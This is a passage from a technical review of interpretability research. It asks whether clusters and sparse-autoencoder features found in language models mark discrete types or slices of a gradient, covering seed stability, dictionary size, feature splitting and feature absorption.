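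The number of clusters found by density-based clustering also depends heavily on the settings. Across the 12 topics in the new responses, raising HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size from 5 to 50 lowered the median count from 32.5 to 4. In the original responses, three settings gave exactly two clusters. The critics called these settings deliberately coarse, but one setting had a minimum cluster size of only 10 and used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. Clustering alone therefore does not refute the original claim.

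### Labels taken from the text

The critics also checked the text directly, without the vectors, by having Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, read each response and record everything it compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 original responses, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving, the supposed second cluster, in 3.3%. The responses contained 144 different comparisons, but 66 appeared only in those of one model that answered with long lists of ideas. Of the 1,995 responses with a single comparison, 92.0% used a river and 13 responses used weaving.

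The distribution therefore has one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones. The new responses show the same pattern, with a river in 80.5% of them and in 85.1% of those that offered just one metaphor. This contradicts the two-cluster description but not the broader concern about sameness, since one idea in 90% of responses is even more uniform than two sizeable clusters. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, and neither team had a reliable set of human answers for comparison. People may also favour the river, a very old metaphor.

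A language model assigned the labels, but they were fairly reliable. When a second instance of the model labelled 100 of the original responses from the text alone, it agreed on whether a river was present in 98. The total number of ideas is less certain because it depends on how finely the labels divide the responses, much as the number of vaginal community types depended on whether researchers counted genera or species. Merging oceans with rivers would make the main group larger, and splitting rivers by what they convey about time would give 139 groups. But no level of detail the critics examined produced a second comparison nearly as common as the river.

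The critics also used the labels to test how well distance between vectors tracks ideas. They compared a pair of responses that shared an idea with a pair that did not, all answering the same prompt. The pair that shared an idea was closer only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Clusters of vectors may therefore reflect length, format or wording as well as ideas.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how alike responses were using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Their baseline was pairs of responses to different prompts, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This baseline has the same weakness as the randomised gut profiles of 2011, because it lacks structure that any real answers to the same prompt would share. When the critics compared responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between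 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. In the original study, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some real convergence remains, but it is much smaller than the original baseline suggested.

### Sentences in a model's reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, clustered the hidden states, or activations, of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model had to cross a small grid drawn in text, collecting a key and unlocking a door on the way to a goal. At each step it wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of four moves. The team split the reasoning behind 1,276 decisions into 153,622 sentences and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence.

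They chose the number of k-means clusters, 12, rather than finding it in the data. A density-based method, which labels only points in crowded regions, classed 77.1% of the sentences, about 118,000, as noise. If the 12 clusters were types, most sentences should lie in dense regions with few in between, so the high share of noise is evidence against types.

However, it is not evidence that the sentences form one gradient. On the evenly spread line, a density-based method with a suitable radius would link all the points into a single cluster and class none as noise. "Noise" means only that a region is too sparse for the chosen settings, and even real groups can look sparse in gpt-oss-20b, whose activations have 2,880 numbers each. The settings can change the result completely. In the original metaphor data, HDBSCAN classed 10.7% of responses as noise in the main analysis, and every response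 in smaller samples with a minimum cluster size of 50.

Averaging activations over a sentence can also fill gaps between clusters of tokens. Suppose the activations for reading the map and for choosing a move formed two separate types. A sentence with 12 tokens of the first type and eight of the second would have an average 40% of the way from the first type to the second. Many sentences with different mixes would look like a gradient, even though no token lay in the middle.

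Okcu and colleagues used the clusters to study how the model settles on a move. They repeatedly interrupted the reasoning, forced a choice and recorded the probability of each move. They defined commitment as the point after which the preferred move never changed. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at commitment, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same decisions. Several clusters were also more common when the preferred move changed, whether from a good move to a bad one or the reverse. The team therefore linked them to revision in general rather than to error detection.

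They called the groups "activation-defined clusters" and used descriptions of the sentences only after clustering, to help interpret the groups. They warned that information a researcher can read from activations may not control what the model does.

Clusters that are only slices of a gradient could produce the same associations. The average probability of the model's final move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, and the team described the change as gradual, not sharp. The commitment point marks where the leading move changes for the last time during that process. If activations moved smoothly from undecided to decided, k-means would still divide them, and a cluster covering the middle stretch would be most common near the commitment point. A separate test on the last few tokens before a forced choice gives some evidence that activations carry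 such continuous information. The team used them to predict how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on length.

### Clusters of token embeddings

In *Denoising Hierarchical Representations*, Ollu and Komodakis (2026) clustered token embeddings, which are vectors that, unlike activations, do not depend on the surrounding text. They used the clusters to improve diffusion language models, which start from noise and gradually recover all the tokens of a text together instead of writing them one at a time.

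K-means++, a version of k-means with well-spread starting centres, assigned every token in the vocabulary to a cluster. The model then learned to recover each token and its cluster at the same time. This improved the text it generated, lowering generative perplexity from 73.6 to 49.4 on one dataset and from 71.1 to 50.4 on another. Generative perplexity is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. Random clusters did not give the same gains, so the k-means clusters hold useful information about the tokens.

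Yet the silhouette scores of these cluster maps were only 0.003 to 0.075, and Ollu and Komodakis declined to read them as well-separated clusters. At 0.075, a typical token is only about 7.5% closer to its own cluster than to the next nearest one. On a line, that would be very poor separation, but in many dimensions even separate clusters can score this low. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the typical distance between two points is about $\sqrt{2000}\approx44.7$ within a cluster and $\sqrt{2100}\approx45.8$ between clusters. This gives a silhouette of about 0.02, although almost no point lies near the boundary. The low scores therefore don't support separate clusters, but they don't rule them out either.

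The comparison with random clusters does not distinguish types from slices, because both would beat random groups. Slices would also explain why clusters help a diffusion model. Ollu and Komodakis found that information about a token's cluster survives more noise than information about the token itself. Likewise, noise that hides a point's exact position on a line can still leave it clear which half the point is in.

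### Interpretable clusters and susceptibilities

A cluster whose members share an obvious theme does not necessarily mark a real division. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of the argument from shared themes to real divisions. It reports 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. Most have a single theme, such as exponents in mathematical expressions, words that introduce a logical conclusion, or commas in lists of email addresses.

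The clusters are made of susceptibilities, which are not activations. The weights stay fixed when a model computes an activation, whereas a susceptibility describes how the model's parts and its predictions vary together when the weights change slightly. Gordon and colleagues sampled many versions of the weights $w$ close to the trained ones. For each token $y$ in a context $x$, and each attention head $C$ (a component that moves information between tokens), they estimated

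$$\chi_{xy}^{C}=-\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right].$$

Here $\phi_C$ is a measurement tied to the head, $\ell_{xy}$ is the model's error in predicting that token, and $L$ is its average error over all tokens. Each token in context gets a list of numbers, one per head. The team computed these lists for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, including code, scientific papers and legal documents.

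Gordon and colleagues' theory explains why the clusters should be interpretable. It treats the reasons one token follows another as a set of patterns, and a token's susceptibilities as a weighted sum of the model's responses to those patterns. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore lie close together. But the weights can take any value, and Gordon and colleagues stress that every token mixes several patterns. If the mixture shifted evenly from one pattern to another, the points would lie along a line with no gap.

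The clustering method does not require a gap either. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. Suppose each point on the evenly spread line is linked to its five nearest neighbours on either side. A slice of 1,000 points from the middle has 10,000 link ends, and only 30 links cross its two boundaries, so its conductance is 0.3%. If the points gradually thinned out near a boundary, about as many links would still cross it, because each point keeps its ten neighbours however far away they are. Conductance on a line therefore reveals an empty gap, but a sparse region hardly changes it.

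A slice of a gradient can also have a clear theme. If points are spread evenly along a line and the line is cut into ten equal slices, two random points from the same slice are on average ten times closer together than two random points from the whole line. If the line ran from cold to hot weather, readers could label the slices with words such as "freezing", "cool" and "mild". Clear labels show that the members of a cluster resemble one another, which is also true of slices. To find a division between clusters, an analyst has to count how many cases near the boundary fit both themes.

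Gordon and colleagues also thought the clusters were genuine because those found in Pythia-14M remained coherent in related models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and half of them matched features from sparse autoencoders. These results make it unlikely that the clusters are accidents of one small model or one method. But if several models represent the same gradient, a slice of it can also remain coherent in all of them and match a feature that is active on that slice.

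Some of the clusters may still be real types, because language contains sharp divisions. One cluster holds full stops used as decimal points and another holds full stops that end statements, and few full stops could be either. Words that introduce a logical conclusion are a less certain case, because "thus" and "therefore" differ only by degree from looser connectives such as "so" and "then".

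## Sparse autoencoder features across random seeds

Researchers can test the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has no cluster boundaries to inspect, by retraining it with a new seed and checking whether the same features appear. A feature that depends on the seed is a poor candidate for a real unit, just as an enterotype count that changes with the seed is weak evidence for types.

### Matching features between runs

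In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which first appeared in 2025, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Their main pair used activations from the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

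The features of an SAE have no natural order, so a feature's position in one run doesn't identify its counterpart in another. Paulo and Belrose matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which adds it to the reconstruction. They matched the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

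Only 42% of the features passed the test for a match across seeds. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% did. Overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

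The strictness of the rule alone does not explain the low figures, because many features failed it by a wide margin. The cosines of the assigned pairs had two peaks, one high and one low. Features that failed the rule were also often interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict where it fired with about 87% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine of only 0.10 and fired on something else.

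Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes a similar view and recommends that researchers report stability across seeds. The evidence strongly suggests that a single SAE can't list every feature, but it doesn't rule out that some features are real, since many reappeared across seeds.

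### TopK and ReLU training

The share of features that reappear across seeds depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs, which penalise the total strength of the active features, than between TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features. They suggested that TopK makes training harder to reproduce because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in an activation can swap one feature for another.

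Gerasimov and colleagues found the same difference on GPT-2. In the table, a stable feature reappears in at least 95% of other runs and an unstable one in at most 5%.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with strength penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with strength penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
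| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The more stable SAEs tend to reconstruct activations less well, but this trade-off accounts for only part of the difference in stability. The SAEs in the second and third rows explain almost the same amount of variance, yet the share of unstable features is about nine times as high in TopK as in the other.

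Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking, with TopK features more consistent than ReLU features in SAEs trained on Pythia 160M. The TopK features had an average matched cosine of 0.80, which is a different measure from the share of pairs above a threshold. They also tuned each type of SAE for consistency, and many features in their ReLU SAEs almost never fired, which lowered the ReLU average. Among TopK features, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many nearly dead features each design has and whether the measure includes them.

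### Reappearance in 96 runs

Two runs can only show whether a feature returned once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, which let them estimate how often each feature returns. They took one run as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other $N=95$. If $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the anchor and $e_j^{(k)}$ that of feature $j$ in run $k$, the estimated reappearance probability is

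$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left\{\max_j\cos\left(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\}.$$

The indicator is 1 when run $k$ contains a close enough match and 0 otherwise. Two features can share a match, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same results.

The mean was about 0.75. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group reappeared in almost none. More training shrank the unstable group at first, but it levelled off at around 8% of features after ten billion tokens. For SAEs of the same size, the unstable group ranged from 22% of features in an early layer of GPT-2 to 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B.

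The features do not divide cleanly into stable and unstable types. According to the table, 52% of the features in the main setup were stable and 10% unstable, which leaves 38%, or about 6,200 features, in between. The threshold can also create two peaks by itself. Suppose the features' average best cosines are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1, and each feature's cosine varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. A feature averaging 0.8 will then almost always pass the 0.7 rule, and one averaging 0.6 will almost always fail. About 36% of the features would be stable, 36% unstable and 27% in between, even though the underlying similarity has no gap. The two peaks that Paulo and Belrose found in the cosines themselves are better evidence of a division, because no threshold had been applied to them.

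### Masking stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues next tested how much each group matters. They set some features to zero, rebuilt the activations from the rest and measured the variance explained. They then put the rebuilt activations back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token.

Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the team removed four unstable features for every stable one. Four typical unstable features together fire more often than one stable feature, but removing them did far less damage on both measures, so their rarity does not explain their small effect.

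The features that recur across seeds thus account for most of the dictionary's effect, which makes a single SAE more useful than the 30% figure suggests. But a feature can be important without being discrete. The main gradient in a set of activations could carry a lot of information, and removing it would hurt the model's predictions just as removing a real type would.

Stable and unstable features also differ in content. Automatic explanations of unstable features tend to mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor". Those of stable features more often mention phrases, grammar or meaning, such as the phrase "no longer" or words related to peace and calmness. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. One wouldn't expect this pattern if stable features were types and unstable ones were slices of gradients, because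 a word either begins with "Tor" or doesn't, whereas calmness is a matter of degree.

### Subspaces that return

When a feature does not reappear in an SAE trained with a different seed, the new SAE may have missed that part of activation space, or it may have represented the same part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features could be used to approximate a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run by their direction worked nearly as well on other runs.

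The unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but still many. The team measured an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 for the unstable sets, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable sets of the same size. Effective rank equals $n$ when a set of vectors spreads evenly over $n$ dimensions. A random subspace of 450 dimensions captures, on average, 59% of a random vector's squared length, so agreement between runs is informative mainly when it comes from a few leading directions.

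### Three directions around a circle

A small example shows how every feature can fail the matching rule when both runs have found the same thing. Suppose that some activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that feature strengths cannot be negative, as in a TopK or ReLU SAE. Two directions can only rebuild the points in the wedge between them, so an SAE needs at least three to cover the circle. Let the first run find directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A point at an angle $\theta$ between the first two is

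$$x(\theta)=\frac{\sin(120^\circ-\theta)}{\sin120^\circ}\,d_{0}+\frac{\sin\theta}{\sin120^\circ}\,d_{120}.$$

At 60 degrees both strengths are 1, and the two directions add up to exactly the right point. The other two thirds of the circle work the same way.

If the second run instead finds directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, they rebuild the circle equally well, but each lies midway between two of the original directions. The best cosine is then $\cos60^\circ=0.5$, so all three features fail the 0.7 rule and the two runs appear to share no features. Yet 0.5 is far above chance, because the cosine of two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.036.

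Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, reported an average matched cosine of about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, an image model. As a first approximation, they took this to mean that half the concepts reappear with a new seed and unrelated ones replace the other half. But the average is also 0.5 in the circle example, where every feature moves by the same moderate amount. Only the spread of the individual cosines distinguishes the two cases.

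If the second run's rotation were random, the nearest old direction would be anywhere from 0 to 60 degrees away. The matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, corresponds to 45.6 degrees, so the features would match in 76% of runs. That falls between the 5% and 95% cutoffs, so they would count as neither stable nor unstable, even though every run described the circle perfectly.

The circle also suggests why ReLU SAEs are more reproducible. The two strengths in the formula add up to $2\cos(60^\circ-\theta)$, which is 1 for a point lying on one of the directions and 2 for a point halfway between them. If the points crowd even slightly around one angle, a penalty on total strength favours placing a direction there, which makes different runs more likely to learn the same directions. TopK limits the number of active features without penalising their strength. With an ideal encoder, every rotation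 of the directions would rebuild the circle from two features at a time, so TopK would not favour any particular rotation.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea of a shared subspace on artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the directions were unrestricted, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight directions. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although SAEs recovered the plane itself more reliably than chance. These 20 were separate units, each either present in an activation or absent, rather than slices of a gradient. A feature's failure to reappear is thus weak evidence that the underlying structure is continuous. The researchers also note that the simulation shows one way instability can arise, and doesn't prove that every unstable feature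 in a real model arises that way.

### Networks with random weights

A convincing explanation of a feature cannot replace these tests. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, a language model wrote an explanation, then used it to judge whether the feature fired on highlighted tokens in new examples.

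The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, particularly in the larger models. They dropped to near chance only in a control that gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared. The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and the explanation that it fires on that word is correct. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas those in the trained networks covered a wider range of tokens in later layers.

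Random networks are a better control than the randomised gut profiles of 2011, which lacked the correlations between genera. They process the same text with the same architecture and lack only what the model learned in training.

Seed stability separates trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply and unstable ones dominated over a wide range of matching thresholds. Explanations of the random network's features could still score highly. Stability therefore reflects something the model learned, but a learned gradient would pass this test as easily as a learned type.

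The instability in the random network is a little puzzling, because words are about as discrete as anything in language. It may arise because GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the SAE has only 16,384 features, so each run could cover a different selection of words. A simulation by Song and colleagues makes this plausible. When they gave TopK SAEs 80 features for data with 800 true directions, the average cosine between runs was 0.60. Too many features also caused disagreement, since each run can keep a different near copy of the same direction. With 160 features for 80 true directions, the average cosine was 0.77 between runs, although it was 0.95 between the SAEs and the true directions.

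### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to pool features across runs, though this requires training several SAEs to produce one. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the features of several SAEs, dropped near duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly tuned the result. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. It scored slightly higher on a standard test of explanations and slightly lower on two tests that remove a concept by switching features off. Part of the gain in stability comes from the selection itself, since the team chose features that reappeared across runs. Some of these features became less stable during tuning, which suggests that seed-dependent directions help with reconstruction.

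Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs, in which every dictionary direction must be a weighted average of reference points, such as the cluster centres that k-means finds in the activations. They reported that this made dictionaries much more stable on image models. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that the runs all started from the same cluster centres, so their dictionaries were identical before training. They compared pairs of runs on Pythia 160M using a distance that is 0 for identical dictionaries. Archetypal SAEs scored 0.170 and ordinary TopK SAEs scored 0.200. TopK SAEs that started from the shared centres were more alike than either, at 0.112.

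When Brzozowski and Chung gave each archetypal run its own random start, the runs moved closer together, but more slowly than ordinary ones. After 50 million tokens, they were about 0.35 apart on a related measure, compared with 0.17 for ordinary runs. These language experiments cover one layer of one small model, without hyperparameter tuning, so anchoring may still help elsewhere. However, agreement between runs is evidence about the data only if the runs started from different points. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Its SAEs all started from the same seed, which probably contributed to earlier reports that their features match well across layers.

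Another remedy is to put the features in a fixed order. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs to rebuild activations from only the first few features, varying the number at random, so that earlier features had to contribute more to the reconstruction. On Gemma-2 2B, the leading features were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, which order features only in a few large groups. The advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and 2,048 of the 4,096 features, and average stability over the whole dictionary was lower than for the Matryoshka SAEs. Ordering would not help with the evenly covered circle either, because no direction there is a better first choice than any other.

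Two SAEs can learn similar dictionaries and still describe the same token differently. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries allow different codes to reconstruct an activation equally well. In their TopK SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only about 40% of the features that either run used for a token were active in both. Allowing negative feature strengths raised these figures to 0.87 and 63% but made reconstruction slightly worse.

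### Stable slices of a gradient

Adding a fourth direction to the circle makes every feature count as stable by the 0.7 rule. If every run finds four directions, 90 degrees apart, each direction from one run lies within 45 degrees of a direction from any other run, however the two sets are rotated. The cosine is at least 0.707, so every feature passes in every run, even if the matched directions don't agree closely. The reappearance probability rises from 0.76 to 1, but the points are still spread evenly around the circle and form no types.

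A stricter threshold would catch this case, but not one in which the data favour a particular cut. The evenly spread line always splits at its midpoint, and slight crowding of points on a circle can likewise fix a feature's position. Nelson and colleagues describe an SAE as approximating a curved surface with flat patches. They give conditions under which different runs recover the same patches, and none of these conditions requires a gap between patches. The reconstruction must be accurate, the surface must be densely sampled, and the features must be distinct enough and occur in varied combinations.

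A continuous region can produce stable features when it has few dimensions and unstable ones when it has many. This is because four directions come within 45 degrees of every point on a circle, but the number needed for the same coverage grows exponentially as dimensions are added.

To tell whether a stable feature marks a type, researchers would have to examine how activations are distributed along its direction. The feature's recorded strengths are unsuitable because TopK sets many of them to zero. An analyst could instead project fresh activations onto the direction and apply the dip test, or count how many tokens fall between the clear cases and the background. Either method needs a large sample, because an average stable feature fires only about 440 times in 100,000 tokens, and a second peak that small is easy to miss.

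## Sparse autoencoder features across dictionary sizes

Before training an SAE, researchers choose how many features its dictionary will hold. This is like choosing the number of clusters for k-means, or whether to classify gut bacteria by genus or species. A feature that reappears with every new seed may still split or vanish in a larger dictionary, so researchers need to test stability across sizes separately.

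### Feature splitting

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small one-layer language model. The SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more, a pattern the researchers called feature splitting.

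One of the three features fired mainly on letters in base64 strings and another on digits. The third fired on strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the team recognized only after noticing that the feature responded to a token that encodes six spaces. These divisions look sharp, but others in the same SAEs look more like slices of a gradient. A feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose split into narrower ones for machine learning, for abstract algebra and topology, and for gravitation and field theory, subjects with no sharp boundaries between them.

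Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, the exact size would matter little, because every dictionary would describe the same features at a different level of detail.

### Stitching

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs converge on a canonical set of units. They called a set canonical if it is unique (no other set would do), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into smaller parts).

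Eight sparse autoencoders from one layer of GPT-2 ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 features. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling of dictionary size, from 2.72 to 1.14 overall, while the number of active features per token stayed between 35 and 44. No dictionary size stands out as complete, just as no number of clusters stands out when k-means divides points spread evenly along a line.

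To find out what the extra features do, the team developed stitching, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They compare each feature in the larger SAE with every feature in the smaller one. If the highest cosine similarity is below 0.7, they class the feature as new and add it. Features above the threshold mostly repeat information the smaller SAE already encodes, so adding them makes the reconstruction worse. Instead, they link these features to their counterparts and swap each linked group as a whole.

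Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 (43%) were new compared with the 768-feature SAE. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the new features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half the difference between the two SAEs. Swapping in the rest almost always reduced the number of active features. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of features passed the similarity threshold, so differences between training runs explain little of the 43%. The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete. Stitching also worked on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, although the team had to lower the threshold to 0.4.

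The threshold may overstate how many features are new. A direction that mixes $n$ perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt n$ with each of them, which is 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. An equal mixture of three old features would therefore count as new. Leask and colleagues partly guarded against this by adding features one at a time and confirming that those below the threshold tended to reduce the error. Adding a mixture of features that are already active would usually increase the error.

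### Meta-SAEs

Some features in the larger SAEs closely matched several features in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those smaller-SAE features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have one feature for each colour and each shape, six in total, and represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each coloured shape, and activate only one. Training favours the nine features because it rewards having fewer active at once, even though they add no information.

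To look for such combinations, the team trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE instead of activations. The inputs were the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 directions of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each input. For the feature that fires on Albert Einstein, it used six:

$$d_{\text{Einstein}}\approx c_1m_{\text{scientists}}+c_2m_{\text{famous people}}+c_3m_{\text{astronomy}}+c_4m_{\text{German}}+c_5m_{\text{electricity}}+c_6m_{\text{capital E}} .$$

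Each $m$ is a direction in the meta-SAE's dictionary, and each $c$ is the strength of that direction. A feature for the Android operating system split into directions for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The parts usually made sense. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decompositions are far from exact.

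The result is good evidence that many features in large SAEs are not atomic, but it does not show that their parts are more basic. On the evenly covered circle from the previous section, the direction at 60 degrees is the sum of those at 0 and 120 degrees, but the direction at 0 is also the sum of those at 300 and 60. Three directions could rebuild a hundred narrow slices of the circle this way without any of the three marking a type.

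### Feature absorption

A general feature can also remain in a larger dictionary but fail to fire on some of the tokens it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to fire on tokens starting with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a simple classifier could identify its first letter from the activation.

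A feature specific to "short", which had absorbed the "starts with S" component of the general feature, fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the classifier's "starts with S" direction as the general feature's was, but the feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off had no significant effect.

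Training produces absorption because it penalises either the total strength of the active features or their number, and combining two features into one reduces both. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. Two separate features reconstruct the activation $p+c$ with a total strength of 2, while one feature pointing along $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it with a strength of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

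Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but when one fired only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. A general feature's failure to fire on some inputs it should cover is therefore poor evidence of a division in the model, since it may only reflect the SAE's training to keep few features active.

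### Hierarchy or ever finer slices

Feature splitting might reveal a true hierarchy, with specific features inside general ones as species sit within genera. Alternatively, a larger dictionary might cut the same gradient into narrower pieces, with no natural stopping point. Both accounts predict more specific features in a larger SAE, so finding them does not help decide between the two.

The loss of the general feature doesn't help either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that, under a penalty on total strength, an optimal dictionary cannot contain one feature that fires only when another is active. For example, it cannot contain both "dog" and "labrador", even if the model represents both. The features have to be mutually exclusive, so "dog" is either split into breeds or restricted to dogs that have no feature of their own.

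The same saving applies whenever two features rebuild one activation. With enough features, training loss is lowest when each direction from a central point to the data has its own feature, which at the extreme means one feature per data point. A lower training loss is therefore not evidence that a dictionary has found real units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes data for which a random dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two features.

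Features that stopped splitting as the dictionary grew would be more informative. Dorrell gave an SAE 30 features for points arranged in a cross, and it used only four, one for each arm. The days of the week could provide a test in a language model. According to the online post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a weekday feature in an SAE with 768 features splits into individual days in one with 49,152. A commenter on the post predicted that the number of day features should stay at seven in larger SAEs. That result would be evidence for seven types. Further splitting would be ambiguous, because an SAE could also give combinations such as Monday in a sports report their own features.

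It also matters whether each fine feature fits inside a single coarse one, as a species fits inside one genus. Slices of a gradient need not nest this way. If k-means cuts the evenly spread line into three pieces instead of two, the middle piece takes half its points from each of the earlier halves. Bricken and colleagues found that features both split and merge as dictionaries grow, forming a structure "more complex than a tree". This counts against a strict hierarchy, but not necessarily against discrete units, since a discrete category such as "blue square" can also fall under both "blue" and "square".

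Counting the tokens that lie between the features that replace a general one would give more direct evidence. The count would likely show a clear gap between letters and digits in base64, and probably none between "the" in algebra and "the" in physics. It should cover varied text, because a hierarchy can depend on the sample. Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of features in a GPT-2 SAE on text like its training data, and all met a condition that rules out strict parent-child pairs. On French Wikipedia, some pairs did not meet it. For example, a feature for French loan words fired every time a certain grammatical feature did.

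### SAEs with nested sizes

One way to keep general features is to train several dictionary sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, placed smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. Apart from a small auxiliary term, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\lVert h-\hat h_{1:m}\rVert_2^2 .$$

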